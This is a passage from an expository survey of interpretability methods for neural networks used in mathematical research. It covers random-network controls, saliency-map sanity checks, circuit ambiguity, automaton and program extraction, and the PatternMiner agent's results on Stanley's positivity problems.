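Information about the input often survives a layer of arbitrary weights. Suppose the hand-built network instead had arbitrary, untrained weights, and its two hidden units computed $\max(0,\, 0.9a - 0.4b)$ and $\max(0,\, 0.7b - 0.2a)$. The first activation minus the second is still positive exactly when $a > b$, so a linear probe would be perfect, but only because the distinction was already present in the inputs and the weights preserved it.

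*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each item, or feature, stands for one concept. Heap and colleagues trained these autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Another language model then described each feature and tried to recognise words that activated it from the description.

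In many cases, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The trained and random models did differ on one measure, the variety of words that each feature responded to. This variety increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while most features in the random models still responded to one word or a few. A description such as "the word *river*" can score highly without revealing any learned computation.

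Mathematical data may not behave like text. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language already has a sparse structure that matches its concepts, because most words are rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be. But a given mathematical task may not be like chess. In PatternMiner's tests, sparse autoencoders did no better than random projections.

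*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Run the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ copies with random weights. If $m$ of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For the subtype probe, the size of the difference would matter more than $p$. If random quiver networks reached 99% and the trained one 99.7%, the difference might be statistically significant, but nearly all of the accuracy would come from the architecture.

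Other comparisons are narrower. Randomising one block of layers shows whether those layers matter, and using a partly trained copy shows when the structure appeared. Randomly rotating the activation vectors mixes up the individual units but leaves a linear probe's best fit unchanged, so it tests claims about what single units represent.

### Saliency maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests for attribution methods. In one, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If randomising the weights or the labels barely changes a method's maps,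 those maps cannot explain what the network learned from the data.

Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map after all the weights were randomized. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes and needs no training.

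When each gradient was multiplied by its input, the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The map of a bird still looked like a bird, however, because the product is zero wherever the input is zero, whatever the weights. Similarly, if the method were applied to a table of a quiver's arrows, every missing arrow would score zero, so even an untrained network would seem to rely on the arrows.

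Davies and colleagues used plain gradients in their study of permutations, so they avoided the methods that failed, but the architecture could still have affected their result. To test this, they could compute saliency for an untrained copy of their graph network, restore the labels and count the extremal reflections among its top-scoring vertices. If these were as common as in the trained network, the excess would come from the shape of the graphs and the way the network passes information along them. Similarly, He and colleagues could train PGExplainer on a quiver network with random weights and check whether it still picked out Vatne's patterns.

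A failed test also needs careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. In pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. The method may therefore have failed the original test partly because right and wrong maps can differ only slightly on ordinary photographs.

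### Large changes in saliency from tiny changes in input

Gradients can also differ sharply between nearly identical inputs. In the hand-built network, the inputs (5.01, 5) and (4.99, 5) both give an output of 0.01, but the derivative with respect to $a$ is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found the same effect in 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted label did not change, but on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes designed to mislead had a larger effect, and in one case moved the highlighted area from a truck to the cloud above it.

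They explain part of this with a simple model whose score is $g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a smooth non-linear function. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes every entry of the gradient by the same relative amount, approximately

$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\;g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}.$$

If each entry of the input changes by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 with $d$ equal entries, that sum is $\sqrt d$. This is about 3.5 for the dozen measurements of a knot and 387 for an image of 150,000 numbers. Inputs with many entries are therefore more vulnerable to small changes in each entry.

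Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the saliency scores are correct at both inputs and that the network itself changes abruptly between them. The saliency map of a single example is therefore an unreliable guide for a mathematician. Davies and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging their scores over a whole dataset and over repeated training runs. The problem takes a different form for discrete inputs such as quivers, where the smallest possible change is a whole arrow, and that may change the correct answer too.

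### Clusters and plots that invite a name

The k-means algorithm returns $k$ groups even when the data have no separate clusters. Suppose a hidden unit's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $k = 2$, the algorithm puts its centres at 0.25 and 0.75, which cuts the total squared distance from the activations to their nearest centre by 75% compared with using one centre. With $k = 3$ the reduction is 89%, and in general $1/k^2$ of the total remains. Dividing a single bell-shaped cloud in two gives a reduction of 64%. A large reduction is therefore evidence of separate clusters only if it exceeds what a single cloud with the same spread would give.

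Real clusters should also reappear with different starting centres and different samples of the data, and few points should lie near the boundary between them. He and colleagues interpreted the two type D̃ clusters as quivers with one cycle and quivers with two. They could have tested this by using the same centres to group quivers with 12 vertices, then counting how many fell in the cluster that matched their number of cycles.

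PCA plots pose a similar problem, because PCA always finds a direction of greatest spread, whether or not that direction is meaningful. The quiver network adds up the vectors of all the vertices, so this direction may simply reflect the number of vertices. Two classes that differ in typical size would then separate on the plot just because of their size. Plotting quivers of one size at a time rules out this explanation.

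Small samples add apparent structure. For 100 vectors of pure noise in 32 dimensions, each direction should carry about 3% of the variance, but the first principal component typically carries about 7%, because PCA picks the direction that happened to vary most in that sample.

When a researcher colours the points by Vatne's subtypes, people also look for boundaries between the colours. A second copy of the plot, coloured by an irrelevant property such as whether the number of arrows is even, shows how much separation appears by chance. A researcher who can choose the projection can also produce almost any picture from a small sample. By Cover's theorem, however 33 points in 32 dimensions are divided into two groups, some projection separates the groups completely.

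### Many hypotheses, and a theorem known in advance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run a very large number of tests without correcting for that number, so some were positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT network with random weights. The researchers gave the network 300 film-review sentences and correlated each principal component in each layer with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$.

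If $m$ independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^m$. For $m = 90$, the number of candidate constants in the search by Hashemi and colleagues, this is 99%. That search had no significance threshold, but it has the same problem, because one of the 90 candidates must score best even if the network contains none of them.

The simplest correction multiplies each $p$-value by the number of tests. The excess of extremal reflections that Davies and colleagues found would remain significant even if they had tried a thousand ways of grouping the reflections, since the corrected value would be about 0.0001. But this correction only guards against chance, and a pattern that the architecture produces every time would pass it easily. The harder cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are patterns of this kind, with effects that are large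 compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

A researcher may adjust the layer, similarity measure, threshold and value of $k$ until the picture looks right, and this searching never appears as a list of tests. This biases the result, especially if the researcher already knows the theorem and so has a definite idea of what the picture should look like. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices of method in the analysis of circuits, the parts of a network that seem to produce a certain behaviour, and concludes that the evidence does not hold up when the method is changed in defensible ways.

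A researcher can reduce this risk by writing down the analysis and the expected result before examining the activations. The researcher can also give the clusters to a mathematician who does not know the theorem. The type D̃ study came close to this by accident, since the team had not read Henrich. A false theorem would also make a good control. If a researcher can "find" an invented division of type D into four families in the same activations, finding Vatne's four is much weaker evidence.

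### Inputs with parts missing

Researchers often delete part of an input to check whether it matters, but the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. The network's answer may then change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the deleted part was important. This may have happened with the disconnected quivers in the deletion test by He and colleagues.

Mathematics has an advantage here because we can often work out the correct answer for the altered input. For example, one type D quiver with five vertices consists of a fork and an oriented triangle. The prongs $a$ and $b$ are joined to $c$, and the triangle is $c \to x \to y \to c$. Deleting the arrow $c \to x$ leaves a fork with a tail, which is still type D. Deleting $x \to y$ instead leaves $c$ in the middle of four separate arms, which is type D̃. A network that had learned the classes would keep its answer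 after the first deletion and change it after the second. Counting all changed answers together would hide this difference. A more informative experiment would keep only the altered quivers that are connected and belong to one of the six classes, and measure how often the network gave the correct answer for the altered quiver.

Replacing a part is often better than deleting it. A researcher could replace one quiver's central pattern with another's, or change a type A piece and keep the central pattern, so that every test input is a valid quiver.

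Retraining the network on the reduced inputs also solves the problem, since those inputs are then no longer unusual, but it produces a different network. When Davies and colleagues retrained with only three measurements of each knot, they did not learn how the original network had made its predictions.

### Several accounts of one network

Even with clean data and good controls, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. For example, if the hand-built network's inputs $a$ and $b$ can only be 0 or 1, it computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

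| Input $(a, b)$ | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The activations don't show whether the output unit computes OR or XOR of the two hidden units, because the two operations differ only when both hidden units are 1, which never happens. OR would then give 1 and XOR would give 0, but forcing both units to 1 gives an output of 2, so the answer depends on how the researcher interprets the 2.

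In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such ambiguities in trained networks. They began with a network that computed XOR using two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough to search completely. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning parts of the network that give every right answer when the rest is removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its units as logic gates without contradicting the activations, or about 45,500 in all.

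They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables inside the network. The test for a match is an interchange intervention:

1. Choose two inputs and an intermediate variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the algorithm on the first input, but give the variable the value it has for the second, and note the answer.
3. Do the same in the network, by patching the activations that supposedly hold that variable.
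4. Check whether the two answers agree.

Méloux and colleagues tried to match just two algorithms for XOR to the network. They found 159 matches that passed every such test, including matches for both algorithms.

The median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000 as the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave just one either, since many were equally simple. These networks and tasks are tiny, and the count includes readings that differ only in which units hold a variable. A mathematician who wants to know only which algorithm a network uses would count far fewer, but even two incompatible algorithms would leave that question unanswered.

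### The danger of a flexible dictionary

Before the patching in step 3, researchers usually apply a map, most often a linear one, to the activations, because a variable may be spread over many units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under certain assumptions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input and that every output remains reachable from every layer.

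The reason is similar to why powerful probes can mislead. If each input produces a distinct vector, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its vector and carry out the algorithm itself, so a successful match shows what the map computes rather than what the network computes.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, this algorithm matched models with random weights in 100% of the tests, although such models cannot do the task. With a linear map, a near-perfect match appeared only in the fully trained model. The non-linear map also failed on names absent from its training data, so testing on new kinds of input exposes at least some false matches.

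*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lends some support to using linear maps, since it reports no known variable with a non-linear form in a large pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks do contain some. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that certain linear maps can also mislead. In one grammar task, such a map found a pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although the two are unrelated. Stricter maps avoided such errors but failed to find meaningful representations in harder tasks.

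Some researchers doubt that a unique explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, perhaps that is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this view, but argues that anyone who claims to have found the network's actual algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. When there is no such evidence, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. *Position* (2026) asks researchers who make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them and test at least one.

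Evidence can sometimes separate rival explanations, as it did for the Clock and the Pizza, but only once someone has thought of both.

### What a proof settles

Most of these precautions stop mattering to the mathematics once someone proves the rule. A proved theorem is true regardless of how many hypotheses people tried, whether an untrained network would have given the same clue, or whether they knew the answer in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accordingly exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses, from its statistical demands. Controls may still save a mathematician from spending months on a false lead.

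A proof does not remove the need for controls, interventions and rival explanations in any claim about the network. Suppose a researcher trains a network to count the faces of convex polyhedra, and every training example has exactly three edges at each vertex, like a cube. The researcher guesses Euler's formula, faces = edges − vertices + 2, and proves it. In these examples, however, the number of vertices is always two-thirds of the number of edges, so the network could be using a shortcut:

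faces = edges ÷ 3 + 2

For a cube, which has 12 edges and 8 vertices, both formulas give 6 faces. Neither the proof of Euler's formula nor any number of further tests on polyhedra with three edges at each vertex can show which formula the network uses. A test on an octahedron can, because an octahedron has four edges at each vertex. It has 12 edges and 6 vertices, so Euler's formula gives the correct answer, 8 faces, while the shortcut still gives 6.

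## How much of the search for rules can be automated?

In almost every case so far, a person turned the activations into a rule, as He and colleagues did with their clusters of quivers. Programs have done parts of this work since the early 1990s. The early ones could extract a complete rule without help, but only one of a particular form. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues gave the whole search to a language-model agent. It proved new theorems, but mostly without looking inside networks.

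### Finite automata from hidden states

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a hidden vector, its state, and computes each new state from the previous one and the next symbol:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A finite automaton also moves from state to state as it reads, but it has a limited number of states, so a small table describes it completely. If the states of a trained network form a few tight clusters, a program can treat each cluster as one state of an automaton and fill in the table.

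Suppose a network with one hidden unit has learned parity, which means reporting whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far. Its activation starts at 0.08, and the string 0101 produces these values:

| Symbol read | Activation before | Activation after | Move between clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 | low → low |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.91 | low → high |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.88 | high → high |
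| 1 | 0.88 | 0.09 | high → low |

The two clusters and the four moves make up the whole automaton. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it, so "low" means an even number of 1s and "high" an odd number. The automaton is correct for strings of any length, although the network might not be.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, automated these steps with a method that Giles and colleagues had published four years earlier:

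1. Cut the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals. With $N$ units, this divides the space of states into $q^N$ cells.
2. Start from the network's initial state and try each possible next symbol.
3. If the new state lands in an unvisited cell, add a state to the automaton and explore from there. Otherwise, just record the move.
4. When no new cells turn up, merge any states of the automaton that can never lead to different answers.

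With ten intervals, the parity network's activations of 0.08 and 0.11 would lie in different cells, and so would 0.88 and 0.91. The search would find four states, and the last step would merge them into two.

In harder cases, the choice of $q$ affects the result. Omlin and Giles trained networks with eight hidden units to recognise strings that a random ten-state automaton accepts. From a single network they could extract several automata that classified every training string correctly but disagreed on other strings. The automaton with the fewest states usually generalised best. The table gives average error rates on new strings.

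| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network | Smallest automaton | Other automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |

The smallest automaton did better than the network it came from, probably because small errors in the network's state build up over a long string, while an automaton is in an exact state after every symbol. This is good for someone who wants the rule, but it also means that the two disagree on more than 4% of the long strings even in the best case, so the automaton does not describe the network exactly.

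### Queries and counterexamples

A grid of cells becomes impractical for larger networks. With 50 hidden units and only two intervals per unit, the grid has $2^{50}$ cells, about a million billion. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids the grid by using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether the network accepts a given string, and whether the current automaton agrees with the network on all strings. If the automaton and the network disagree, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

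Running the network answers the first question. For the second, Weiss and colleagues' program roughly divides the hidden states into cells, starting with just one. This division defines a second automaton, which the program compares with the one from L*. When the two disagree about a string, the program runs the network on that string. If the L* automaton was wrong, the program gives the string to L* as a counterexample. If the division was too coarse, the program splits one cell and compares the automata again.

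This method recovered exactly the intended automaton in 36 of 54 experiments with networks trained on small random languages, with a time limit of 30 seconds per experiment. It also exposed networks that had not learned the intended rule. One network had correctly judged whether each of 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings was an email address, but within seconds the method found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

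The hidden states were essential for this. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by testing random strings instead, they found none for the email network in 400 seconds, apart from a string they had supplied at the start. For a network trained to recognise balanced brackets, using the hidden states produced an automaton that could handle eight levels of nesting, compared with two when using random strings. Clustering the states with k-means failed on both networks, even with 100 clusters. However, the method produces a huge automaton when a network has no simple rule. After three minutes, the automaton for the email network had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing.

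### From hidden states to Python code

An automaton lists moves one by one, so it cannot express a rule such as "add the last two numbers" for numbers of any size. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a program that instead turns a recurrent network into Python code. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then translates the hidden states into bits or whole numbers and looks for a short formula for each update.

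MIPS finds whole numbers by looking for regular spacing in the activations. If a hidden unit has the activations 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the activations are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. A set of $b$ bits appears as $2^b$ clusters, and MIPS tries every way of labelling them and keeps the shortest program. The parity network has two clusters, so there are two labellings. If "even" is 0, the program starts with $a = 0$, replaces $a$ with $a$ XOR $x$ for each new symbol $x$, and outputs $a$. If "even" is 1, the program is longer because it has to output $1 - a$.

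For the addition of two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the answer's current digit and the carry. If $s$ and $t$ are the next digits of the two numbers and $c$ is the carry, the program writes $c$ XOR $s$ XOR $t$ and carries 1 when at least two of the three are 1, which is the addition method taught in school, applied to binary. Michaud and colleagues used the proof-checking language Dafny to verify that the program correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. A computer could have tested all of these pairs, since there are only about a million, so a proof for numbers of any length would have added more.

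MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. But the comparison was uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo saw only an input list and an output list of ten numbers in each of three attempts, while the networks trained on batches of thousands of examples. It is also weak evidence about today's language models, which are far stronger.

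Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so the score is better read as a measure of how often extraction works, and extraction failed about half the time. Almost half of the 32 successful programs only copy, add or subtract entries of a list. MIPS found the rule for addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8. In some failures, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table of updates, so no short formula fitted. In others, the network stored a continuous quantity, which MIPS cannot translate into bits or whole numbers.

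### An agent that runs the whole search

PatternMiner, the system of Zeng and colleagues, leaves the form of the rule open. A person supplies a broad mathematical goal, a limit on time and computing power, and optionally some papers to read. The language-model agent then chooses a prediction task related to the goal, generates examples with mathematical software and trains a small model. The model can be a neural network, but was often a set of decision trees or a linear formula. When the agent finds counterexamples to a conjecture, it uses them as training data for the next round. It can attempt a proof at any time, and the attempt then undergoes an adversarial review for mistakes.

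The agent's work on Kronecker coefficients is a good example of this loop. These are whole numbers that describe how representations of the symmetric groups multiply, and each depends on three partitions of a number $n$. (A partition is a way of writing $n$ as a sum, such as (2, 1) for 3.) The agent trained decision trees to predict when the coefficient is zero and saw that they relied mostly on the largest part of each partition. This led it to an inequality, due to Murnaghan, that holds whenever the coefficient is positive:

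$$n - \lambda_1 \le (n - \mu_1) + (n - \nu_1)$$

Here $\lambda_1$, $\mu_1$ and $\nu_1$ are the largest parts. The agent then guessed that the same inequality would hold after removing the two largest parts of each partition. This fails for (1, 1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 1), where the coefficient is 1 but the remaining parts are 1, 0 and 0, and 1 is greater than 0 + 0. Among the zeros that Murnaghan's inequality did not explain, the agent noticed many hooks, which are partitions with at most one part larger than 1. That led it to a second known theorem, Rosas's result that the coefficient is at most 2 if two of the partitions are hooks.

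### Results on five of Stanley's problems

The problem about Kronecker coefficients comes from a 2000 survey by the mathematician Richard Stanley. The survey lists problems about quantities that are never negative, or seem never to be, although their definitions involve subtraction. The usual question is what these quantities count. For instance, the coefficient of $x^2$ in $(1+x)^4$ is 6 because there are six ways to choose two objects from four. Zeng and colleagues ran PatternMiner on five of these problems, with the following results.

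| Problem | Sessions | Rediscovered | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker coefficients | 17 | Murnaghan's inequalities, Rosas's bounds | None |
| Schubert structure constants | 61 | Two conditions that force a constant to be zero | A limit on projection tests, a positivity inequality |
| Row sums of character tables | 33 | Formulas for hooks | A fast formula for another family |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients | 62 | Combinatorial invariance up to length 12 | Restrictions on a failure at length 13 |
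| Monomial immanants | 32 | None | Positivity for a larger family |

None of this answers Stanley's questions in full. On the Kazhdan–Lusztig problem, PatternMiner worked on the related invariance conjecture, and OpenAI's later proof of that conjecture made the new restrictions redundant. Those restrictions had been quite severe, since a failure at length 13 would have required a coefficient of at least 126 for permutations of 12 entries, but the largest such coefficient for up to 11 entries is 28.

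Schubert structure constants come from multiplying certain polynomials, one for each permutation. The constant $c_{u,v}^w$ is the coefficient of the polynomial for $w$ in the product of those for $u$ and $v$. For example, the polynomial for 213 is $x_1$, and its square $x_1^2$ is the polynomial for 312. So when $u$ and $v$ are both 213, the constant is 1 if $w$ is 312 and 0 for every other $w$. One of the rediscovered conditions is that if the constant is positive, every descent of $w$ (a position where an entry is larger than the next) must also be a descent of $u$ or $v$. In the example, the constant for 231 must therefore be 0, because 231 has a descent in second place and 213 has one only in first place.

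The constants also count the flags that satisfy certain conditions. A flag is a nested sequence of subspaces, such as a point on a line in a plane. A projection test ignores some of the dimensions and checks whether any flag meets the conditions that remain. If none does, the constant must be zero. PatternMiner proved that for every $n \ge 5$, some permutations of $n$ entries have a zero constant that no projection test can detect if it ignores even one of the $n - 3$ relevant dimensions. Any test that keeps a fixed number of dimensions will therefore miss some zeros. The new positivity inequality concerns a refined version of the constants and settled two conjectures that Chen, Fan, Xiong and Yao made in 2026.

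The formula for row sums is easier to illustrate. The character table of a symmetric group has a row for each partition of $n$ and a column for each type of permutation. For $n = 3$, the row for (2, 1) is 2, 0, −1, with sum 1. PatternMiner considered the partitions $(n-k, \nu)$, where $\nu$ is a fixed partition of $k$ and only the first part grows. It proved that their row sums $R$ are the coefficients of a product:

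$$\sum_n R(n-k,\nu)\,q^n = \frac{N_\nu(q)}{(1-q)\cdots(1-q^k)} \prod_{i \ge 1}\frac{1}{1-q^i}$$

This holds once $n$ is large enough for $(n-k,\nu)$ to be a partition, and the polynomial $N_\nu$ depends only on $\nu$. For $\nu = (1)$, $N_\nu = 2q - 1$, and the coefficient of $q^3$ is indeed 1. Adding up a row directly for $n = 100$ takes more than 190 million terms, so the formula saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't show what the row sums count.

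An immanant is a variant of the determinant in which other weights replace the plus and minus signs. Stanley asks whether certain immanants have only non-negative coefficients when written in terms of Schur functions, a standard family of symmetric polynomials labelled by partitions. Lesnevich and Hikita had settled the coefficients for hooks, which are partitions whose second part is at most 1. PatternMiner extended the result to partitions whose second part is at most 2.

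### What the small models contributed

The small models were most helpful with results that were already known. Decision trees pointed to Murnaghan's inequality, and transformers trained on products of Schubert polynomials pointed to the descent condition. Even for these results, a network may not have been necessary. In a later check, Zeng and colleagues searched 37 hand-picked features without using a model's predictions and recovered the same Schubert conditions. That check benefited from hindsight, because the features came from the earlier investigation.

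The new theorems mostly came from computed examples and algebra. For the immanants, for instance, the agent worked out the first case beyond hooks by hand, noticed that the known hook formula cancelled a negative term, and generalised the cancellation. The proof did not use the classifier trained on related data. The row-sum formula came from the known theory of character polynomials. The agent had also trained a linear model to match each negative contribution to a different positive one, but on test data the model matched 17 negative contributions to only 12 different positive ones. That is five repeats, compared with typically four for models with random weights.

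The limit on projection tests is the result to which machine learning most plausibly contributed. The agent repeatedly collected zeros that its current conditions could not explain, and a run without this step ended with six isolated examples. But the two runs also differed in other ways, including the guidance people gave. That guidance was decisive in the successful run, where the agent kept finding zeros that needed five, then six, then seven dimensions to detect, until the researchers told it to look for a construction that worked for every $n$.

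Zeng and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, count how often the agent used five common strategies. The most common was changing the question, with 17 instances. The agent turned a feature that a small model relied on into a conjecture 11 times, or in about one in six of the 64 instances. The total of 64 includes 10 instances of restricting a problem to a smaller class of objects. The printed figure for that strategy is 13, but the counts for the five problems add up to 10.

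### Does looking inside a model lead to a better rule?

Zeng and colleagues tested automated rule search on a transformer with six layers of 16 attention heads. The transformer had learned which two consecutive values to swap in a permutation $v$ to make a Schubert constant positive. Two agents, both using the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, each had an hour to write a mathematical rule for the same choice. Both had the transformer's predictions on 320 pairs of examples, and one also saw how patching each attention head between the two examples of a pair changed the prediction.

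The researchers then applied both rules to 249 new pairs of examples. The examples in each pair had the same $u$ and $v$ but different $w$, and no swap was valid for both, so a rule that ignored $w$ could not get both right.

| Result | Rule written without head evidence | Rule written with head evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples right | 174 of 249 pairs | 214 of 249 pairs |
| Single examples right | 423 of 498 | 457 of 498 |
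| Pairs that only this rule got right | 6 | 46 |

One rule is clearly better than the other, but the experiment had only one session per condition, and two agents with identical information might also have written rules of different quality. Testing the rules on more pairs would not resolve this. The content of the rules also leaves the cause of the difference unclear. Both rules used the same family of inequalities, but the better one added a known procedure called descent cycling and a way to choose between the remaining swaps. These ideas come from Schubert calculus, and Zeng and colleagues do not explain how evidence about attention heads would have suggested them.

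The heads themselves explain only part of the transformer's behaviour. Zeng and colleagues picked out four heads whose outputs, when copied together between examples, had nearly four times the effect of random sets of four. Yet when they set those four outputs to zero, the transformer still got 215 of the 249 pairs right, compared with 248 before. When they zeroed all the other heads instead, it got 80 right.

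A more convincing finding, supported by both interventions and a proof, was that the transformer chose between possible swaps partly by using the positions of values that were not candidates for swapping. PatternMiner proved that some information of this kind is necessary. It found two inputs that match on a long list of measurements at the candidate values but have different correct answers, 4 and 5. No rule that uses only those measurements can get both right, as the transformer did.

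Sparse autoencoder features were not measurably better than random projections at separating zero constants from positive ones. On 59,441 examples, the best of 1,024 autoencoder features scored 0.9854, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best of 1,024 random projections of the same activations scored 0.9855.

High accuracy on ordinary test data could also mislead the agent. A one-question decision tree for the immanant problem classified all 279 test examples correctly, but 268 of them had the same label. The agent exposed the tree's weakness by automatically searching for difficult examples of the other label, all 15 of which the tree got wrong.

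### Compared with asking a language model directly

Language models can now settle open conjectures without training a small model. Zeng and colleagues mention the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude, and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. They argue that as proofs become plentiful, good conjectures will become the scarce resource, and that small models can help supply them.

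To see what the workflow adds, they gave each of the five problems to two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with 15 minutes per attempt and no small models. The agents submitted 66 claims, and reviewing agents accepted the arguments for 53. Most were formulas for special families. PatternMiner's results tended to be more general, but it had dozens of sessions per problem and some human guidance, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the workflow was the reason. On the row sums, a direct attempt came closer than PatternMiner to answering Stanley's question. It described, for every partition, a collection of objects whose size equals the row sum, although there is no known efficient way to tell which objects belong to the collection.

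A smaller comparison was better matched. Two agents had the same data, the same tools, an hour each and up to 50,000 queries to search for zeros that projection tests miss. Only one was told to train and use a small model. Both found zeros that needed four, five and six dimensions to detect, but the agent with the small model needed far fewer queries:

| Dimensions needed to detect the zero | Queries without a small model | Queries with a small model |
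|---|---|---|
| 4 | 438 | 78 |
| 5 | 7,112 | 784 |
| 6 | 18,591 | 2,953 |

Using 80% to 90% fewer queries would be valuable in problems where each example takes a lot of computation. Again, there was only one session per condition, and the researchers chose to count queries after they had seen some of the progress. Both agents found the same mathematics, so the small model reduced the number of queries without changing the result.

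This comparison tests whether training a small model helps, but an agent can use the model's predictions to guide a search without looking inside it. The attention-head experiment tests whether looking inside helps, but it produced a rule that imitates a trained model, not a new theorem. A study of whether interpretation helps agents discover mathematics would need three groups with equal budgets: one without small models, one that could use only their predictions, and one that could also examine their activations. It would also need many sessions in each group, since a single lucky idea can decide a session's outcome.

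## Does recovering a known theorem show that the model understands it?

A proof can show that a recovered rule is true, but not what the network has learned about it. Some researchers say that such networks understand mathematics, while others call the same networks collections of shortcuts. The two groups are often making different claims, and it helps to distinguish at least four.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
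|---|---|
| Correlation: the activations differ between the theorem's cases | A probe or clustering that beats random labels and an untrained network |
| Use: the output depends on that difference | Interventions that change the output as the theorem predicts |
| Extension: the network applies the rule outside its training range | Correct answers on larger or unfamiliar inputs where shortcuts fail |
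| Generality: the network treats the rule as a general fact | Success on new tasks that depend on the same rule, after few examples |

The claims get stronger from top to bottom, but evidence for a stronger claim can mislead if nobody has tested the weaker ones. For example, a network that counts faces with the shortcut edges ÷ 3 + 2 would also give correct answers for larger polyhedra with three edges at each vertex, without using Euler's formula.

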